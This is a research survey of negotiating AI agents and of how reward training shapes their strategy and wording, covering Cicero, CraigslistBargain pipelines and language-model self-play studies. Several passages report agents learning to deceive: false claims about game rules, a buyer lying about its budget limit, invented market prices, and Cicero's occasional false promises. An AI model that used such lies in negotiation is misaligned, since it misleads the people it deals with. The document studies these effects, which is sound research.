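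Whether a negotiating agent's text stays readable depends on who has to understand it. A chain of thought has no reader whose confusion would lower the reward. Messages to a bargaining partner do, and if the partner is a person or a frozen model of one, obscure wording leads to fewer deals. If the partner is also learning, this pressure to write clearly largely disappears, as it did for Alice and Bob. A modern negotiating agent produces both messages and reasoning, so its messages could stay in clear English while its reasoning becomes harder to read.

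## Systems that learn strategy separately from wording

Reranking kept an agent's English readable by using reward to choose among finished sentences. A designer can also separate strategy from wording earlier, with one component choosing what to do and another putting that choice into words. Cao and colleagues proposed this for agents that learn from each other. In the same year, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built such a system in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, but it learned its strategy first from human dialogues and then from reward.

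### Turning sentences into acts and back

To get conversations about real goods, He and colleagues collected 1,402 Craigslist advertisements and had Mechanical Turk workers haggle over them as buyer and seller. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of it. The resulting corpus, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 dialogues. Researchers still train language models on this kind of task, as in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026).

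In one dialogue the item is a ten-year-old television listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer calls 275 a little high and asks, "How about 150?" If the system were the seller, it would handle the message in three steps:

1. **The parser** applies hand-written rules that look for prices and key words. It reduces the message to a coarse dialogue act, propose(150), and drops the remark about the television's age.
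2. **The manager**, a neural network, chooses the next act. It sees the item and the earlier acts but none of the wording. For a seller, prices run on a scale where the listing price is 1 and 70 per cent of it is 0, so $150 becomes −0.52. The human seller countered with $245, or 0.64 on this scale, and the manager learns from many such replies.
3. **The generator** searches the recorded dialogues for counter-offers that people made in reply to a first proposal. It favours those whose preceding message resembles the buyer's, picks one, and fills in the price. A stored reply such as "How about [price]?" becomes "How about $245?"

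Because the manager chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act, programmers can also overrule it. In a hybrid version, a learned model picked the kind of act and a rule set the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. When the buyer raised the bid to $225 against the human seller's $245, the seller accepted, whereas this rule would have countered with $235.

### Reward on acts compared with reward on words

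He and colleagues scored each sale on a linear scale. A buyer got 1 for paying the target price, a seller got 1 for receiving the listing price, and both got 0 at the midpoint between those prices. The television's midpoint was $233.50, so a sale at $225 scored about 0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller. During reward training, a failed negotiation scored −1.

One agent learned to choose words directly, so training on reward could change any of its wording, while the other used the pipeline, where training on reward changed only the manager. Both trained against frozen imitation models. Mechanical Turk workers then bargained with each agent and rated how much it behaved like a reasonable person on a scale from 1 to 5.

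| Craigslist negotiator | Human-likeness | Score in completed deals | Deals reached | Score if failures count as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Learned acts with the price rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Reward, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |
| Reward, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |

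The published scores appear to cover only completed deals, since an agent that usually fails to reach a deal could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. The last column is calculated from the two before it and includes the failures.

Separating strategy from wording kept reward training from degrading the agent's language. After reward training, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of the word-based agent's messages, and it nearly always opened with "i can pick it up". The act-based agent kept using varied human sentences, and people rated it more than a point higher.

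Reward training did not produce a better bargainer. Both reward-trained agents held out for their target price, and most people refused. The same happened in the game with books, hats and balls. The act-based agent averaged 3.3 points and the word-based agent 2.9, while people playing each other averaged about 5.4. He and colleagues attribute this to the frozen partner used in training, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence. The agent with the hand-written price rule did best when failed negotiations were counted, which suggests that a modest rule about conceding helped more than thousands of games against a compliant partner.

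### Asking an expert about unfamiliar acts

Kwon and colleagues, whose 2021 experiment kept updating the training partner, used dialogue acts to detect when the learner had moved beyond the partner's data. Their agents had only five acts: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. After a batch of games, the partner gave each game a novelty score:

novelty score = lowest log *p*(learner's act | conversation so far)

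Here *p* is the probability that the partner's model assigned to the act. If it assigned the learner's three acts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.002, the score is ln 0.002, or about −6.2. The 500 games with the lowest scores went to the expert model, and the partner then learned from the expert's replies. Acts suit this method because an improbable act is usually an unusual move, while an improbable sentence may only be oddly phrased.

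One test game had a book, three hats and a ball. The learner trained on reward alone repeatedly demanded everything and got no deal. The learner with the updated partner asked for and got the book, two hats and the ball, scoring 9 points to the other side's 2. That deal is Pareto-optimal, because the learner could not give up anything more without losing points. It is also very uneven, so a high rate of Pareto-optimal deals does not imply that an agent compromises much.

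The method worked even when the learner and partner began with random settings and no dialogues, although the expert they consulted had learned from the full human corpus. Kwon and colleagues meant the expert to stand in for people, and estimated that 50 volunteers could annotate 500 games in ten minutes. When the agents started from more varied data, however, sending the expert randomly chosen games worked better than sending the most novel ones. The agents exchanged acts instead of sentences, so the experiment tested strategy but not wording.

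### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, but an attack often needs another player's support, so the players have reasons both to cooperate and to betray each other. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero, an agent that played this game with people in English (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

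Cicero's counterpart to a dialogue act is an intent, a set of planned moves for the speaker and the recipient. Its language model learned first from internet text and then from the messages in 40,408 human games. To train it to write from a plan, the researchers had to infer the plan behind each recorded message. They could not rely on the moves people finally made, because players lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained another model to predict moves from conversations that looked honest. To infer the plan behind a message, they gave this model the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented agreement. On a small test, the inferred plans matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

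A planner chose the moves. It predicted each player's behaviour by combining the expected value of a move with the probability that a model of human play gave to it:

*p*(move) ∝ *h*(move) × exp(value(move) / λ)

Here *h* is the human-play probability, which depends on the board and the conversation, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows *h*. Suppose the human model gives 80 per cent to a move worth 0.3 and 20 per cent to a move worth 0.4. The planner then predicts the better move with a probability of 22 per cent when λ is 1, 40 per cent when λ is 0.1, and 97 per cent when λ is 0.02.

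Messages affect planning through *h*. In one position Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce, and its plan depended on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an English retreat with 85 per cent probability and began to withdraw. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an English attack with about 90 per cent probability, so it attacked Edinburgh with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. The planner could still reject England's proposals, and when England demanded that Cicero abandon two territories in return for peace, it refused because this left Cicero too exposed.

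Cicero learned the values of positions through self-play, with the same bias towards human behaviour. An earlier agent without that bias was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, because it ignored the norms that human allies expect. The self-play involved moves but no conversations, so the language model was never trained on reward.

Cicero's language model wrote each message based on Cicero's own planned move and, of the moves the recipient was likely to make, the one best for Cicero. This made Cicero largely honest about its plans, but sometimes too open with enemies. One filter therefore removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, and others removed messages that were nonsense or contradicted the plan.

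Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI. Cicero scored 25.8 per cent on average, and its opponents scored 12.4 per cent. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The league results do not separate the planner's contribution from that of the messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of message gained a player only 0.2 territories more than random old messages did, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 territories.

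They then ran 24 games with people who knew that bots were present. Cicero won 20, compared with the 14 or so it would have won by chance, given that it filled 99 of the 168 seats. Whichever country it played, it also held more territory on average than people did. Its advantage did not come from persuasion, since people switched to a move 10.9 per cent of the time when Cicero suggested it, compared with 21.1 per cent when another person did.

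People marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1 per cent of those from other people. Yet an automatic detector found broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, but an agent may still sound dishonest without breaking commitments more often than others do.

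### Solvers and language models since 2025

Large language models have made it much easier to build the part of a system that writes messages, but deciding what should choose the offers is harder. *FishBargain* (2025), a selling assistant for an online flea market, has a planner choose from a hand-made list of actions and a language model write the reply. In *PieArena*, a language model also does the planning, in private, before the agent writes the message the other side sees.

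Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, gave that job to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for finding the best allocation under constraints. Their agent, built on GPT-4o, plays the campsite game with food, water and firewood. It estimates what the partner wants and whether the partner's latest offer was more or less generous than the one before. The solver then looks for divisions that maximise

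own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

subject to a cap on the agent's own score. Against a greedy partner the agent set λ at about 0.9, which gives the partner's score little weight, and against a generous one at about 0.3. Lowering the cap makes the agent concede, and the solver then picks the concession that the partner values most. A simulated partner estimates how likely each division is to be accepted, and the agent weighs that against its choice of tactic.

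| Agent playing a GPT-4o partner | Agent's score in completed deals | Partner's score in completed deals | Walk-aways | Agent's score over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the solver | 24.31 | 14.50 | 16% | 21.22 |
| Without the solver | 20.75 | 16.83 | 4% | 20.12 |
| Small model trained with reward | 18.86 | 19.06 | 0% | 18.86 |

The averages imply that a walk-away was worth 5 points to each side, so the solver added 3.6 points per deal but only 1.1 per game. Against a partner instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85 per cent of the time and averaged 7.9 points. Six experts rated its offers as more strategic than its partner's (2.91 against 1.98 on a four-point scale), but nobody bargained with it directly.

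A competition in August 2026 tested designs that separate strategy from wording against a large, changing pool of opponents. In GLEE, agents and people divide a sum of money, haggle over a price, or play a seller who recommends products to a buyer. Each result is scored as a percentile among payoffs in the same situation.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a rule-based system with template messages and no language model. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, used solvers for the numbers and a language model for the messages. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, used rules fitted to opponents' recent behaviour.

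| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Srivastava and Aqlan | 26th of 71 ranked accounts |
| Arnold | 55th of 198 teams |
| Galat and Rizoiu | In bargaining, 11th of 460 agents two days before the close and 96th of 488 at the close |

The totals count different things, so the table does not rank the entries. The last row also shows that ranks are unstable, since that agent's rank changed over the two days while its bargaining policy stayed the same.

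When Srivastava and Aqlan replayed logged games with the equilibrium strategy alone, it lost 5 to 8 percentile points, even in replays where the logs determined every response. Their final agent used equilibrium theory mainly to decide what to accept, and based its demands on what similar players had obtained.

Arnold's solver failed because it could not represent an erratic opponent. It estimated the opponent's patience, measured as the fraction of value the opponent keeps after each round of delay. One odd offer from an erratic opponent raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92. If the agent's own fraction were 0.9, the standard formula would then cut the agent's demand from 69 to 47 per cent of the money.

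These designs also let researchers change the wording while keeping the strategy fixed. In Arnold's persuasion games, buyers accepted 68 per cent of sales pitches that appealed to loyalty and 50 per cent of those that appealed to care. In price negotiation, the type of appeal made no significant difference. But the agent chose its appeals partly based on what had worked before, so the link between appeal and acceptance may not be causal. Galat and Rizoiu assigned wording at random in the persuasion game. Replacing their standard message with a bare "Yes" or "No" changed sales by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Emotive language did no better. The randomised result deserves more weight, although it covers only a few message styles and cannot exclude small effects.

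### What separation protects

The argument for separating strategy from wording is that drift cannot enter through a component that reward never changes. Reward changed the manager in He and colleagues' system, but the generator still drew on sentences people had written, and hand-written rules still determined what each act meant. Cicero's language model also stayed fixed while its planner learned.

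The protection against semantic drift depends on keeping the link between the components fixed. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied a strategy game in which one network writes instructions and another carries them out. When both learned together from reward, an instruction to build one kind of unit could come to produce another. Training on several versions of the task reduced the total mismatch on their measure from 2.98 to 1.98.

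Even with a fixed generator, an agent can learn to use a sentence for a different purpose than people normally do. He et al. also rewarded some agents for long conversations. When the act-based version played the buyer, 42.4 per cent of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2 per cent for other models. A person would reasonably take "How old is the item?" as a sign of interest. The literal meaning of the question was unchanged, but the agent asked it to prolong the conversation.

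### What separation costs

People have to design the acts by hand. He et al.'s parser treated "great" as a sign of agreement, so it could label a seller's "It is in great condition" as accepting an offer unless another rule applied first. A new game also needs new acts, and rules that detect a price can't detect a division of hats. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had a network learn its own representations of sentences instead. This avoids the manual work, but no designer has fixed what the learned representations mean, so the method loses part of the protection against drift.

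Acts also limit the strategies an agent can learn. In the television dialogue, the seller's full reply offered $245 with free delivery, and the buyer answered with $225 including delivery. The parser recorded only counter(245) and counter(225). Delivery might have been worth more to the buyer than the $20 difference between the offers, but a manager that receives only prices cannot learn to trade delivery for a price change. Reward training would not help, because no act represents delivery.

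Cicero had a similar limit. Its intents contained only moves, so the planner could not decide to ask a question, reveal a secret or explain an earlier betrayal. It also did not account for how a message would affect a relationship over later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents but found them harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. These limits may be why Cicero was less persuasive than people. Because the planner could use language for only a few purposes, the small benefit of Cicero's messages does not show that language matters little in Diplomacy.

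Finally, the words may not match the plan. Experts judged 93 per cent of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. A filter caught 65 per cent of the contradictory messages and discarded 24 per cent of all messages. These small tests suggest that about 3 in every 100 messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan, or about four per game. Cicero could also change its plan after sending an honest message, leaving the recipient with a false promise.

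Language models now follow instructions more reliably, and designers give them narrow instructions. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a simulator sets the action and price, and a separate "voice" model must repeat the exact price and add no new information. The message can still fail to match the strategy for ordinary reasons, such as a software fault. One such fault made Galat and Rizoiu's agents send the standard message for 54 minutes when the experiment called for a persuasive one. They found it by comparing the messages sent with the design.

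An agent can also choose a better strategy without expressing it in the conversation. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GLEE agents extra information about how each opponent behaved. In persuasion games, the information had a negative estimated effect when it could change only the choice of strategy, which a restricted component then carried out. When it could also change the message or purchase, the estimate rose to +5.9 percentile points, although the margin of error included zero.

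Training a single model on the negotiation's outcome removes the connection between separate strategy and wording components, and lets the reward shape how the model persuades as well as the price it negotiates. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way that earned more than twice the reward of frontier models, including GPT-5.4. Such a model can discover tactics that no designer listed as dialogue acts, but the reward then directly affects its wording.

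## Language models trained further by negotiating with each other

The networks of 2017 learned both English and bargaining from the same few thousand conversations about books, hats and balls. A large language model has already learned English, including how people make and refuse offers, from general text before it is trained on the game. Researchers can therefore skip the recorded negotiations and train the model on the outcomes of its own games. This combines the top-down route, since the language comes from people, with the bottom-up route, since the model practises with other agents. It is still unclear what recorded human negotiations add once a model has learned the language.

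### Ten rounds of copying its own better games

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, took Lewis and colleagues' game and made the amount of conflict adjustable. If a player's items are worth *X* to that player, and the partner's items are worth *Y* to the partner, then

player's reward = *X* + λ*Y*

At λ = 0 this is the 2017 game. At λ = 1 both players receive the joint total, and at λ = −1 each receives the difference between the two scores. The 6–10 division of one book, one hat and three balls would pay as follows:

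| Version | Human's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 game (λ = 0) | 6 | 10 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 16 | 16 |
| Strictly competitive (λ = −1) | −4 | 4 |

The researchers used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that OpenAI let outsiders train further. The prompt gave the rules but no sample dialogues, because in early trials the model copied any tactics in the samples, such as announcing its exact values.

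In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and every game produced two records, one from each player's side. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores, trained the model to reproduce them, and used the trained model in the next round. This method discards bad games, whereas REINFORCE also learns from them by making the choices in them less likely.

Mechanical Turk workers then played 1,175 games with models from different stages of training. In the 2017 game, workers earned a bonus of 20 cents per point, so a poor deal still paid more than no deal. Liao and colleagues found that this bonus scheme encouraged workers to finish games as fast as possible.

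| Version | Partner | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 game | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 2017 game | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

GPT-4 with no extra training averaged 4.3 against itself in the 2017 game and 8.8 in the cooperative one, so the weaker model overtook it. In the cooperative game, people helped the untrained GPT-3.5, for example by suggesting which items it should claim. They had less reason to help when their interests conflicted with the model's.

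### More deals at the same price

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. After training, the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8 to 96.4 per cent between two copies of the model, and from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent with people. Dividing the average score by the share of games with a deal gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training, with either kind of partner.

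Liao and colleagues tested this by correlating scores with the number of training rounds. In games with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across those that ended in a deal. Only 49 per cent of the trained model's games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal division.

The selection rule helps to explain this. In the first round, about 34 of the 500 games ended in a deal and the average score was 0.4, so any record with even one point was above average. The model therefore learned from every deal it made, good or bad. In later rounds the threshold rose to nearly 6 points, but some players reach 8 or 9 because their values happen to fit their partner's. A rule based only on the score can't distinguish those players from skilled ones.

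The model first learned how to play. Before this training, GPT-3.5 invented items, changed its values mid-conversation, and submitted proposals in the wrong form. It made formal errors in 14 per cent of games of the 2017 type and 56 per cent of cooperative games, and training brought both figures below 1 per cent. This is almost the reverse of the effect of reward training in 2017, which gave agents slightly more points per deal with people but fewer deals.

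The filter also affected the model's language. In the 2017 game, conversations became shorter and used fewer different words from round to round. In the cooperative game they grew longer, and the vocabulary held steady or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that when interests conflicted, long arguments often ended without a deal, so the filter removed them, while cooperative partners gained by telling each other everything. Repeated copying probably narrowed the vocabulary further, because a phrase filtered out in one round was rarer in the next. Nothing in the reward discouraged changes in wording, and Sullivan and Koller's theorems allow unlimited drift under such conditions, but people could still understand what the model wrote after ten rounds.

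Messages also became more consistent with the game. GPT-4 flagged messages that misstated the player's own values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The flagged share fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the 2017 game and from 24 to 4 per cent in the cooperative one. The last two faults lead directly to conflicting entries and a score of zero, so the filter would remove them even if it had no effect on honesty.

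Liao and colleagues contrast the fall with the deception that Lewis and colleagues reported, and conclude that mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict. The contrast is weak because the count combines lies with mistakes, and the 2017 tactic of asking for unwanted items need not involve a false statement about values. GPT-4's labels also differed from the researchers' on 8 of the 100 messages they checked, so a rate of 6 per cent may be largely labelling error.

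### What 300 human games added

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on existing games before putting them through rounds of self-play. One copy trained on 300 games from the 2017 human corpus, all of which had ended with points, and the other on a comparable number of games that GPT-4 had played against itself. The table shows scores with people in the 2017 game.

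| What the model saw first | Before self-play | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human games | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4's games | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

Training on the 300 human games immediately raised the model's score from 0.7 to 4.8, about the level it had reached after ten rounds of self-play without them. The 2017 imitation model, which learned from nearly twenty times as many dialogues, had scored 4.7 with people, though those workers were paid differently. General pre-training therefore seems to have sharply cut the amount of negotiation data a model needs.

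The human games also seem to have been replaceable, since GPT-4's games, which involved no human negotiators, led to the same peak after two rounds. If the 300 human games had taught bargaining skills that a model cannot learn through self-play, the model trained on them should have stayed ahead. They probably served mainly as examples of what a finished game looks like, which a model can get from its own successes or from a stronger model.

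These comparisons are rough. The human games were spread over about two dozen models, so each average probably comes from around 50 games. A drop from 5.8 to 3.6 in one round also suggests that the scores were unstable.

### A private convention in plain English

The strictly competitive version (λ = −1) failed. An unequal division gives one side a negative reward, and that side would do better to refuse, because making no deal gives a reward of zero. Two players who understand this will agree only on equal scores, which also give a reward of zero. So few games earned a positive reward that the researchers also kept games that ended in a valid deal with zero reward.

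The model then reached more and more agreements with itself, but in preliminary tests about 95 per cent of its games with people ended without agreement. It had learned to enter the items that the *other* player should receive. If two copies agree that the first will take the three balls and the second the book and the hat, the first may enter "book and hat" and the second "three balls". The entries add up to the pool, so the game accepts the deal, although each copy gets what the other should have received. A person who has been promised the balls will enter "three balls", the model will enter the same, and both will score zero.

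This is a convention in David Lewis's sense, since either way of filling in the entry works if both players use it. The model's knowledge of English did not prevent this convention, because the rules specified the correct way but the reward did not favor it. Liao and colleagues blame the small number of successful games, which let a few accidental successes set the pattern. They advise using the method only when the starting model has a good chance of succeeding in the intended way.

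In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in newer methods. In one of their games, two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model trade five kinds of resources, and the copy with the more valuable holdings at the end wins. During ordinary self-play, the training reward and game length rose normally, but the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell.

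This happened because nearly all the games began to end the same way. Reward training compares each result with the recent average, so a model whose games are almost all draws receives almost no signal.

The remedy detects this state, then compares the common result with the highest average so far and rare results with the lowest. Suppose draws count 0, wins 1 and losses −1, and the average has ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. At full strength, a draw counts as −0.2 and a rare win as 1.2, which encourages the model to try something else. In the trading game, the 4-billion-parameter model won 32 per cent of its games against three outside models, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for the same model trained with other self-play methods. Most of the improvement was against the older Gemini models. Against GPT-5.1, it won 18 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the best alternative.

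### Honest messages and greedy claims

Several later studies replaced copying with reward training like that of Cao and colleagues. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) turned Cao and colleagues' item-splitting game into text and used it to further train pre-trained models. In one version, two players divide coins over several rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims exceed the number of coins available, the game scales them down in proportion.

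The reported scores are consistent with a pool of ten coins. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If both report their hands truthfully and the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the average is 50. Models trained on their own score alone ended at 27.5 in every run. Models trained on the sum of both scores reached 49.9 with each other, but against the selfish models they scored 17.5 while the selfish models scored 50.6.

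The selfish models kept telling each other their hands truthfully, and then both claimed everything, while Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents ended up repeating a meaningless symbol. The difference comes from pre-training, which had given the messages a meaning before the game began. When a player claims all the coins whatever it hears, its partner gains nothing by lying to it, so the reward did not train the models to stop telling the truth.

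This honesty disappeared when lying was rewarded. Piche and colleagues also trained a small model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort. The small model learned to make false claims, such as that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted these claims and asked for less. Like the frozen partner of 2017, it never learned from its losses, so the lie kept working.

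Cao and colleagues suggested that agents with a memory of earlier games might learn to trust each other. The models in this experiment saw the hands and claims from previous rounds, but ordinary reward training still made them greedy. The learning rule from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, which makes cooperation depend on past dealings, helped. Models trained with it averaged 41.6 with each other and lost narrowly to the greedy ones, 26.2 to 30.0. A new model that trained against a frozen version of this agent learned to cooperate with it. But two of the eight runs still produced greedy models, and when the researchers used the same settings on a model from another family, its text became malformed in all three runs.

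### One small model in six games

In August 2026, Microsoft researchers tested transfer between games, which Lewis and colleagues had planned to do. Using SocialRL, a training recipe they describe in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of six games. Four came from the human corpora: the 2017 game, the campsite game, haggling over Craigslist items, and the job interview. The other two were arranging a meeting time (Calendar) and buying from a seller online (Marketplace).

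The reward came only at the end and depended on how well the agent could reasonably have done. In the games with several kinds of items, the researchers first found the Pareto-optimal divisions in which neither side would rather have the other's pile, and took the agent's best share among them as a reference *m*. If the agent actually obtained a share *z* of its 10 points,

reward = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)], where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

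The reward rises slowly at first and most steeply around *m*. In the game with one book, one hat and three balls, the 6–10 division leaves neither side envious, so the agent's reference is 1. Its four possible scores of 0, 4, 6 and 10 points then earn rewards of 0, 0.08, 0.23 and 1. An agent offered 4 points should hold out for 10 if its partner will give in more than 8 per cent of the time. If the reward were simply the points scored, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

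This reward encourages stubbornness, yet the trained model failed to reach a deal in only 0.5 per cent of its 2017-type games. People had walked away from 43 per cent of their games with Lewis and colleagues' most stubborn agent. Either the new model conceded when it needed to, or its partners were more accommodating than people are. The researchers do not name the models it trained against, so it is hard to tell which.

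Scores in the next table range from 0 to 1. In each row, the trained model is the version trained on that game.

| Game | Untrained model | Trained model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 game | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Campsite | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Job interview | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Calendar | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
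| Marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The small model matched GPT-5.2 on average, but GPT-5.5 did better in every game except the job interview. Training helped the small model most in the two price games, where the untrained model did poorly because its opening offers were close to its limit and it often revealed that limit.

The researchers then tested each trained version on all six games. The table shows the change from the untrained model in hundredths of a point, with the game each version trained on in bold.

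| Trained on | 2017 game | Campsite | Craigslist | Job interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 game | **+7** | +2 | −4 | 0 | +7 | −2 |
| Campsite | +1 | **+3** | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Craigslist | −2 | +2 | **+27** | −3 | −4 | +32 |
| Job interview | +3 | +4 | +1 | **+12** | +7 | −1 |
| Calendar | +2 | 0 | −15 | −17 | **+24** | 0 |
| Marketplace | −3 | −1 | +18 | −11 | −3 | **+66** |

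Training on haggling over prices in one setting helped greatly with haggling in another. Training on either the 2017 game or the campsite game, which are almost the same task with different goods, improved results on the other by one or two hundredths, about the size of the variation between repeated tests. Training on arranging meetings made the model much worse at haggling and job interviews. The model seems to have learned habits such as opening low and hiding its limit, which suit one kind of payoff, more than any general ability to negotiate.

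One model could still learn all six skills if the games came in a suitable order. The researchers put Calendar first so that the later games could repair the damage it did, and ended with an average of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for a random order.

The system made limited use of human data, taking its scenarios (the items, values and advertisements) from the corpora. The model learned four games from reward alone. In the two price games, it first learned by imitation, because the untrained model almost never tried a low opening offer and so had no success to learn from. The researchers call this stage distillation, which suggests that another model wrote the examples.

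Demonstrations may not be necessary even there. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 30-billion-parameter buyer that learned from reward alone to open with low offers, within the first dozen training steps. The larger model or the different setup could account for this.

### How reward taught models to say "final offer"

Training also changed how the models talked. The Microsoft researchers measured the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer", "firm" and "non-negotiable". It rose from 1 to 11 per cent in the campsite game, from 2 to 43 per cent in the job interview, and from 3 per cent to 13 or 23 in Craigslist, depending on the count. In the 2017 game it stayed at 2 per cent. Polite phrases also became more common, rising from 16 to 59 per cent of messages in the campsite game.

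The imitation stage and the reward stage had different effects in the Craigslist game. Before training, buyers mentioned their own private target price in 52.7 per cent of messages. After imitation, they mentioned it in only 1.0 per cent, while mentions of comparable market prices rose from 3.7 to 29.6 per cent. The game gave buyers no market prices, so they made some of these up. Firm language became common only in the reward stage.

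The 30-billion-parameter buyer went through a similar change in four stages. First it learned to open with very low offers. Then it refused to move from them, and sellers walked away. Next it raised its opening offers slightly and began to make deals again. Finally it lowered them again but kept sellers talking longer, and about 90 per cent of feasible negotiations ended in a deal. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $10, moved up to $30, and told the seller it could go no higher, and the seller accepted.

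The buyer had $26 left, so the statement was a direct lie about a limit, unlike asking for an unwanted ball. It was also cheap talk, so a seller who had met many such buyers would learn to ignore it. This seller was a fixed model that never learned from earlier games. If both sides had kept learning, the phrase might have stopped working or been replaced by another.

### Four sizes of seller

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (October 2026), Tabacof and Joglekar studied how the benefit of reward training depends on a model's size. They trained four versions of Google's Gemma 4 to sell contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and service plans. The sellers saw no sample dialogues. They practised against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, and then negotiated with two buyers they had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

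A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. Each trained model played 1,152 games. The researchers tried two learning rates, one three times the other. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. The table gives the score before training and the gains from each rate.

| Parameters | Score before training | Gain, lower rate | Gain, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
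| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.078 | 0.080 |

At the lower rate, larger models seemed to benefit much more. At the higher rate, the pattern largely disappeared and the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most. As in ASAPP's runs of Cao and colleagues' game, trying only one setting could have led to the wrong conclusion. Each model trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The two smaller models also have a different internal design from the two larger ones.

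Part of the skill was setting the terms first. The 31-billion-parameter seller named at least one contract term in its first message in 26 per cent of games before training and in 99.7 per cent after training at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the buyer's loss equalled about nine tenths of the two larger sellers' gain. At the higher rate, it equalled about half, and the rest of the gain came from better trades.

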